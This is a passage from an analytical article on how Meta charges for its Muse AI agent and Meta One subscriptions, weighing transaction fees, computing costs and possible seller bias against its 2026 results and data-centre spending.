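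Subscriptions would help, since a Power subscriber pays $240 a year and a Maximum subscriber $1,200, but Meta expects most people to stay on the free tier. Fees and subscriptions together could reach the target only if people used the agent for much more of their ordinary spending, including groceries, insurance and holidays.

Zuckerberg may have meant something easier to achieve, because in the Chinese translation he adds that the revenue figure refers to what Muse users bring in across all of Meta's apps. If so, a user who already earns Meta $300 from advertising would need to add only a few dollars through Muse to exceed the old level.

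The plan also departs from Meta's usual practice of building an audience before looking for income. In *Meta's Muse AI*, Sunny K S took Zuckerberg's answers on the call to mean that he wanted to earn money from the agent sooner, and linked the urgency to its costs.

### The cost of running an agent

An agent uses much more computing than a chatbot because it takes many steps and reads a new page or form at each one. Zuckerberg said Muse was using a lot of computing in the short term. He expects Meta to make it more than ten times as efficient within a year and, if such improvements continue, highly profitable within several years.

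Developer prices give a rough estimate of what it costs to run Muse. A task that uses as many tokens as the afternoon of coding described above would cost $3.45 at Meta's Standard rate, which a $10 fee on a pair of boots would cover. If a user had Muse search for a flat every day for a month, and each search used that many tokens, the total would be about $104. Meta would collect no fee, because the user hasn't bought anything, and a $20 Power subscription would cover fewer than six of the searches. If Meta achieves its tenfold improvement, the month of searches would cost about $10, which the subscription would cover.

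Meta's real cost is surely below its Standard price, perhaps far below, and many tasks will be much shorter than the one in this example. The example still shows why a fee on sales can't replace the monthly plans. Much of what an agent does for people, such as sorting email or planning a week's training, doesn't end in a purchase.

### Whether an agent paid by sellers serves the buyer

The fee would give Meta a financial interest in what people buy and where. Suppose the boots cost $200 at a shop that pays the 5% fee and $185 at one that doesn't. The buyer would save $15 at the second shop, but Meta would earn $10 only if they bought from the first. If every shop paid the same percentage, Meta would still earn more when the buyer chose a more expensive pair.

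In *Meta free-agent economics*, Neely (2026), an adviser on technology and business, predicted that Muse would stay free for users and earn money in ways they would not see, from "sponsored recommendations, preferred merchants" and a cut of every transaction. The prediction that Muse would stay free was already inaccurate, since Meta had been selling the $20 and $100 plans for almost three weeks. Meta has since announced the cut of transactions, but not sponsored recommendations or preferred merchants. Axios reported at the launch that Muse contained no advertising.

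Osmonbekov raises the related concern that people who let Muse shop for them also let Meta influence which sellers they find. Someone browsing a shop's website can at least see what else is there. Muse records everything it does, so users can see which pages it visited, but not why it recommended one pair of boots over another.

Commissions don't necessarily bias advice. Hotel booking sites take them from hotels, and travellers still find the sites useful, partly because they can sort the results by price and compare them with another site. Meta also risks losing customers, because a subscriber who pays $1,200 a year and catches Muse overspending will probably cancel. There is no evidence so far that Muse favours any seller. Meta could reassure people by telling them whether it earns a fee when they approve a purchase, and by publishing a rule that fees don't affect the ranking.

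Meta promised at launch that Muse wouldn't share users' conversations, or the data on their virtual machines, with its advertising systems. In October, Zuckerberg described an option for users to connect Muse to Meta's other services to improve the content and ads they see. This is compatible with the promise if users have to opt in. By default, Meta trains its models on people's exchanges with Muse, but users can turn this off. Meta has announced a discount for leaving training on in Muse Code, but not in Muse.

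### Agents that work for businesses

Meta was already charging some businesses in June for an agent that chats with their customers. Since September, its professional Meta One plans have included an allowance of automated replies. Customers don't pay to ask the agent questions, such as whether a shop is open or a jacket comes in blue.

Holloway (2026) reported in *Meta Expands Muse AI Agent to Target Small Businesses* that at the end of September Meta also offered small businesses Muse itself, which works for the owner, with connections to Shopify, Stripe and the messaging service Slack, and new safeguards on spending. According to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Agentic Strategy Is Coming for the Main Street Back Office* (2026), the move could start a larger contest for what small firms spend. Zuckerberg said in October that owners who want Muse to help their business grow, and companies that want it for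 their staff, can pay for a subscription.

Meta ultimately wants customers' agents to deal directly with sellers' agents. A boot shop could then pay Meta for an agent that answers customers' agents, and pay again when Muse completes a sale. Large retailers can build their own agents and bargain over the sales fee, but a small shop that already depends on Instagram for customers would find both charges hard to avoid.

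### Muse, Meta One and the glasses

Meta sells the Muse plans separately from Meta One, although both have a tier at about $20. It does not list Muse among Meta One's benefits. Someone who wants more AI videos and more use of the agent would pay $27.99 a month for Core and Power together, or $39.99 for Premium and Power. The names are easy to confuse because some reports call Muse's $100 Maximum plan "Max", which is also the name of the $499 Meta One plan that Bell described.

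The link to the glasses is closer. Meta promised at the launch that Muse would come to them soon, and Zuckerberg said in October that it would arrive the next month. He said Muse was central to how the glasses will make money, because Meta doesn't price the hardware to earn a large profit and expects Muse to increase the number of paying subscribers. Meta had defended the conversation focus limit in much the same way in July, but the argument suits Muse better because every Muse task uses Meta's servers.

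Meta also returned to charging for help with hearing. At its Connect event on 23 September, Zuckerberg announced hearing enhancement for supported glasses. The feature turns them into an over-the-counter hearing aid, cleared by the American regulator, for people with mild to moderate hearing loss. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent*, reported that it would launch in the United States later that year and would cost $150 or be included in a Meta One subscription.

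This is a much better offer than the one in June. Owners can pay once, as they would for a hearing aid, and Meta now openly addresses people who hear poorly. The $150 price is the same as seven and a half months of Premium, so a long-term user who doesn't want the other benefits would save money by paying once.

At the same event, Zuckerberg announced the Muse Charm, a keychain-sized device for talking to the agent without a phone, which Meta planned to release in December. Muse itself was available in four countries by November. People in India were on a waiting list, and Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* (2026) gave expected prices there of ₹1,799 and ₹8,999 a month, which Meta had not confirmed. The cheaper plan would cost about 8% less than Meta One Premium does in India. On 7 December, Meta announced in *Meet Muse* (2026) that Muse had reached the European Union.

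## What subscriptions could earn against what AI costs

If all 15 million subscriptions and trials that Meta counted in September had been for Meta One Premium at full price, they would have brought in about $3.6 billion a year. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. Advertising pays for most of that. Subscriptions are too small to cover much of it, but they could help pay for running AI for the people who use it most.

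### A legal settlement caused most of the fall in profit

Meta (2026) reported its results for July to September on 21 October. The table's last column excludes a $9.89 billion legal charge.

| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 without the charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $51.2 billion | $64.6 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Costs and expenses | $30.7 billion | $51.6 billion | $41.7 billion |
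| Operating income | $20.5 billion | $13.0 billion | $22.9 billion |
| Operating margin | 40% | 20% | 35% |

A charge unrelated to AI caused the 37% fall in Meta's operating income. It came from an August agreement with state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health and social media, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Without the charge, operating income would have risen 11%.

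The charge accounts for about 15 of the 20 percentage points that Meta's margin lost. Meta lost the other five because its remaining costs rose 36% while its revenue rose 26%. Li named infrastructure and payments for other companies' AI models among the main causes of the cost increase.

Net income is also a poor guide. It more than tripled, from $2.7 billion to $9.9 billion, only because a tax charge of almost $16 billion had depressed the 2025 figure.

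Free cash flow, which Meta calculates as cash from operations minus capital expenditure, shows the effect of AI more clearly. In the third quarter, operations brought in $32.8 billion and capital expenditure was $34.9 billion, so free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion. It had been about $12.4 billion in the first quarter and $0.8 billion in the second. The settlement can't explain much of this because Meta is paying it in instalments, as *Muse刚火，小扎就催它挣钱了* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 字母榜, pointed out.

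On the day of the results, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The penalty is unrelated to AI and is about seven times what 15 million Premium subscribers would pay in a year. Meta plans to appeal.

### Capital expenditure in 2026 and 2027

Meta has twice raised the low end of its 2026 forecast without changing the high end. The range was $125 billion to $145 billion in May, $130 billion to $145 billion in July and $135 billion to $145 billion in October.

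Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September. To reach the bottom of the range, it would have to spend another $49 billion in the fourth quarter, 41% more than in the third. Reaching the top would take $59 billion. Meta forecast revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion for the fourth quarter, so capital expenditure could equal two thirds to four fifths of revenue. Some of this may be spending delayed from the third quarter, when investors had expected $41 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

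Li declined to give a figure for 2027 on the July earnings call but said Meta's plans were "geared towards maximizing 2026 and 2027 capacity" (Meta, *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). For 2028 and later, Meta is securing land and power but putting off decisions about chips, which lets it slow down if demand is lower than expected.

A cut in 2027 therefore seems unlikely. Melissa Otto, an S&P Global analyst whom Gerut cites, expected capital expenditure on technology infrastructure across the industry to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. If Meta's grew at the same rate from $140 billion, it would reach about $213 billion, though neither Meta nor Otto forecast that figure.

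### What Meta reports about subscription income

Meta still doesn't report subscription income separately, but combines it with WhatsApp messaging fees in "other revenue". Payments for the developer interface and the Muse plans presumably belong there too, though Meta hasn't said so.

| Quarter | Other revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Share of total revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter 2025 | $690 million | 59% | 1.3% |
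| First quarter 2026 | $885 million | 74% | 1.6% |
| Second quarter 2026 | $1,007 million | 73% | 1.7% |
| Third quarter 2026 | About $1,100 million | 59% | 1.7% |

The 2025 figure comes from PPC Land's *meta reports 26 revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* (2025). The second-quarter figure comes from the results Meta (2026) published in July, and the latest figure comes from 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the October call.

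The line passed $1 billion for the first time in the second quarter, but it is hard to see any effect from the new plans. It was growing by 59% a year in late 2025, before Meta had sold any Plus plans or AI allowances, and it grew by 59% again in the first full quarter that the Plus plans were on sale worldwide. Meta One launched globally only two weeks before that quarter ended, so the AI plans can't have contributed much yet.

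Many of the 15 million were probably on free trials or signed up late in the third quarter. Other revenue rose by about $90 million between the second quarter and the third. If 15 million people had started paying $2.99 a month at the beginning of July, their subscriptions alone would have added about $135 million. Meta might record the money after app stores take their commission, which would reduce the figure to around $94 million, but then WhatsApp's messaging fees would have had to stop growing.

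### What 15 million subscribers would bring in

Meta's 2026 revenue should be about $256 billion if the fourth quarter comes in at the midpoint of the company's forecast. The midpoint of its capital expenditure range is $140 billion. The table compares both figures with what 15 million people would pay in a year if they all had the same plan.

| | Cheapest Plus plan | Core | Premium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
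| Price per month | $2.99 | $7.99 | $19.99 |
| App-store commission (assumed 30%) | $0.90 | $2.40 | $6.00 |
| Inference cost (invented) | None | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| Left for Meta per month | $2.09 | $3.59 | $7.99 |
| Paid by 15 million people in a year | $0.54 billion | $1.44 billion | $3.60 billion |
| As a share of revenue | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| As a share of capital expenditure | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
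| Left after both deductions | $0.38 billion | $0.65 billion | $1.44 billion |
| As a share of capital expenditure | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The commission is at the high end. Apple and Google have traditionally taken up to 30% of a subscription bought inside an app, but in many cases they take less, and Meta avoids the commission when people pay on the web. The inference costs are based on the invented figure used earlier, ten cents per AI video, and on a Core subscriber making 20 videos a month and a Premium subscriber making 60. If each video cost Meta two cents, Premium would leave it $12.79 a month per subscriber instead of $7.99. At 25 cents, Meta would lose about a dollar a month on each Premium subscriber. The table also leaves out support staff, card fees and tax.

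The Premium column greatly overstates revenue for 2026, because nearly all of the 15 million subscriptions were probably for plans without AI. The first column is much closer to what Meta had in September, though even that column assumes every subscriber was paying.

A Premium subscriber pays $239.88 a year, so Meta would need about 5.8 million of them to cover 1% of its capital expenditure, or $1.4 billion, before any deductions. After the assumed commission and inference cost, it would need 14.6 million. To cover the whole $140 billion after those deductions, it would need about 1.46 billion, more than the number of monthly users it had announced for Meta AI in 2025.

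This comparison slightly understates how much of the cost subscriptions could cover, because Meta buys a data centre once and uses it for many years, while subscribers pay every year. If we also assume that the assets Meta buys in 2026 last seven years on average, they cost $20 billion a year, and the $1.44 billion left from 15 million Premium subscribers would cover about 7% of that. But Meta would still have to pay for electricity and staff, and it will buy more chips in 2027.

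Growth could narrow the gap somewhat. Truist forecasts $20 billion from subscriptions in 2030, which equals a seventh of Meta's capital expenditure in 2026. Muse's own plans would also help. If one in ten of the ten million people with Muse accounts in October paid $20 a month, Meta would take in $240 million a year, in addition to its planned fees on purchases.

### The case that Meta needs the money

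Meta has started to fund its spending in ways it didn't need before. It bought back $22.9 billion of its own shares in the first half of 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. It raised $24.9 billion in new long-term debt in the second quarter. In July it announced a venture with the investment company BlackRock to develop a data centre in El Paso, Texas. By the end of September its debt of $83.7 billion was slightly larger than its $82.4 billion in cash and securities.

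字母榜 argued that this pressure explains why Zuckerberg wants Muse to earn money earlier than Meta's past products did. Muse launched with paid plans, which fits that argument, as does Wang's remark that power users' subscriptions help cover its computing costs.

This reading is also more plausible because subscriptions can be useful without paying for all of Meta's AI, as long as they help close the gap that other income leaves. Operations brought in $97 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about $11 billion more than Meta's capital expenditure. If they bring in as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, their total for the year will be $5 billion to $15 billion less than capital expenditure. The $1.44 billion from 15 million Premium subscribers would cover between a tenth and a quarter of that shortfall. The gap may be smaller, though, because the end of the year is usually the best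 season for advertising.

Meta's plan for new shares is weaker evidence. In October it announced a class of stock without voting rights, partly to raise money for investments. But The Straits Times explained that the shares would also let Zuckerberg sell stock to pay a possible California wealth tax without giving up control of the company. Meta therefore had a reason to create them even if it had plenty of cash.

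### The case that advertising pays

Advertising revenue was $63.1 billion in the third quarter, $13.0 billion more than a year earlier. That increase is more than three and a half times what 15 million Premium subscribers would pay in a full year. If AI raised Meta's annual advertising revenue by 1%, it would add about $2.5 billion, more than Meta would keep from their subscriptions after costs.

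Meta says AI has done considerably more than that. Li told investors in July that newer models for understanding users, combined with Meta's main model for ranking ads, had increased ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions (purchases or other actions an advertiser wants) by 15.7%. An improvement to the ranking of Reels, Meta's short videos, increased Instagram sessions by 0.15%, a small gain but on a service with two billion daily users. In October, Li credited another change with raising time spent watching Reels on Instagram by more than 4%.

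These are Meta's own measurements, and they don't translate directly into revenue. Advertisers who get 15.7% more conversions may pay higher prices, or they may get the better results without paying more. Li also attributed the higher ad prices to an improving economy, and in July to exchange rates. Meta showed more ads too, partly because it had more users and adjusted how many ads they see. Spending through Advantage+, Meta's automated advertising tools, had reached a rate of $75 billion a year by July, but advertisers would probably have spent most of that with Meta anyway.

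Some of the AI that improves advertising consists of ranking systems that Meta would want even without a chatbot or agent. Zuckerberg said in July that a substantial amount of Meta's computing goes towards training models. Growth in advertising can show that Meta can afford this training, but not that the training is worth its cost.

Still, Meta's own account of its finances supports the second reading. In October, Zuckerberg said strong cash flow from the core business would pay for expanding Muse in the short term. A few days later, according to 东方财富网's *Meta预计2026年资本开支最高1450亿美元* (2026), Meta listed its funding sources as cash from operations, debt, partnerships and equity. Subscriptions would count toward cash from operations, but Meta didn't list them separately. On the July call, Li called subscriptions one of "two additional revenue streams", along with the developer interface.

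### Rationing and testing

If advertising can pay for AI, Meta needs another reason to charge users, and a shortage of compute is a good one. Zuckerberg said on the July call that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand", and Li said that even the core business could use more of it profitably. Meanwhile, the number of people who talked to Meta's free assistant each day had risen 60% since Meta rebuilt it around Muse Spark, and by October the average user was spending twice as long with it as in April.

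Charging for use beyond a free limit helps Meta decide who gets its scarce computing. Someone who makes videos for fun will probably stop at the limit, while someone who makes them for work will pay. Zuckerberg wants to go further with the agents Meta sells to businesses. He expects Meta to charge more of these businesses by results, which would let it "run an efficient auction over our compute", as it already does with advertising space.

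Rationing explains the limits on AI videos well, but not the Plus plans or the charge for conversation focus, which save Meta almost no computing. Both make more sense as ways to find out what people will pay for. Zuckerberg said in July that Meta would offer "a variety of different tiers and pricing options" for Meta One as demand grows, which suggests the current prices are still an experiment.

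The second reading fits Meta One better. The plans earn too little to be a serious source of funds for data centres, and when Meta launched them, its operating cash flow for the year to date still exceeded its capital expenditure.

Muse is a harder case, because its running costs grow with every user and Meta wants billions of them. Suppose a free user costs Meta $1 a month and a subscriber to the $20 plan costs $6 (both figures are invented). After a 30% commission, each subscriber leaves Meta $8, enough to cover eight free users. To break even, Meta would need one user in nine to subscribe, a high share for a consumer app. If Meta makes Muse ten times as efficient, as Zuckerberg expects within a year, a free user would cost ten cents and a subscriber 60 cents. Each subscriber would then cover 134 free users, so Meta would need fewer than one user in a hundred to subscribe.
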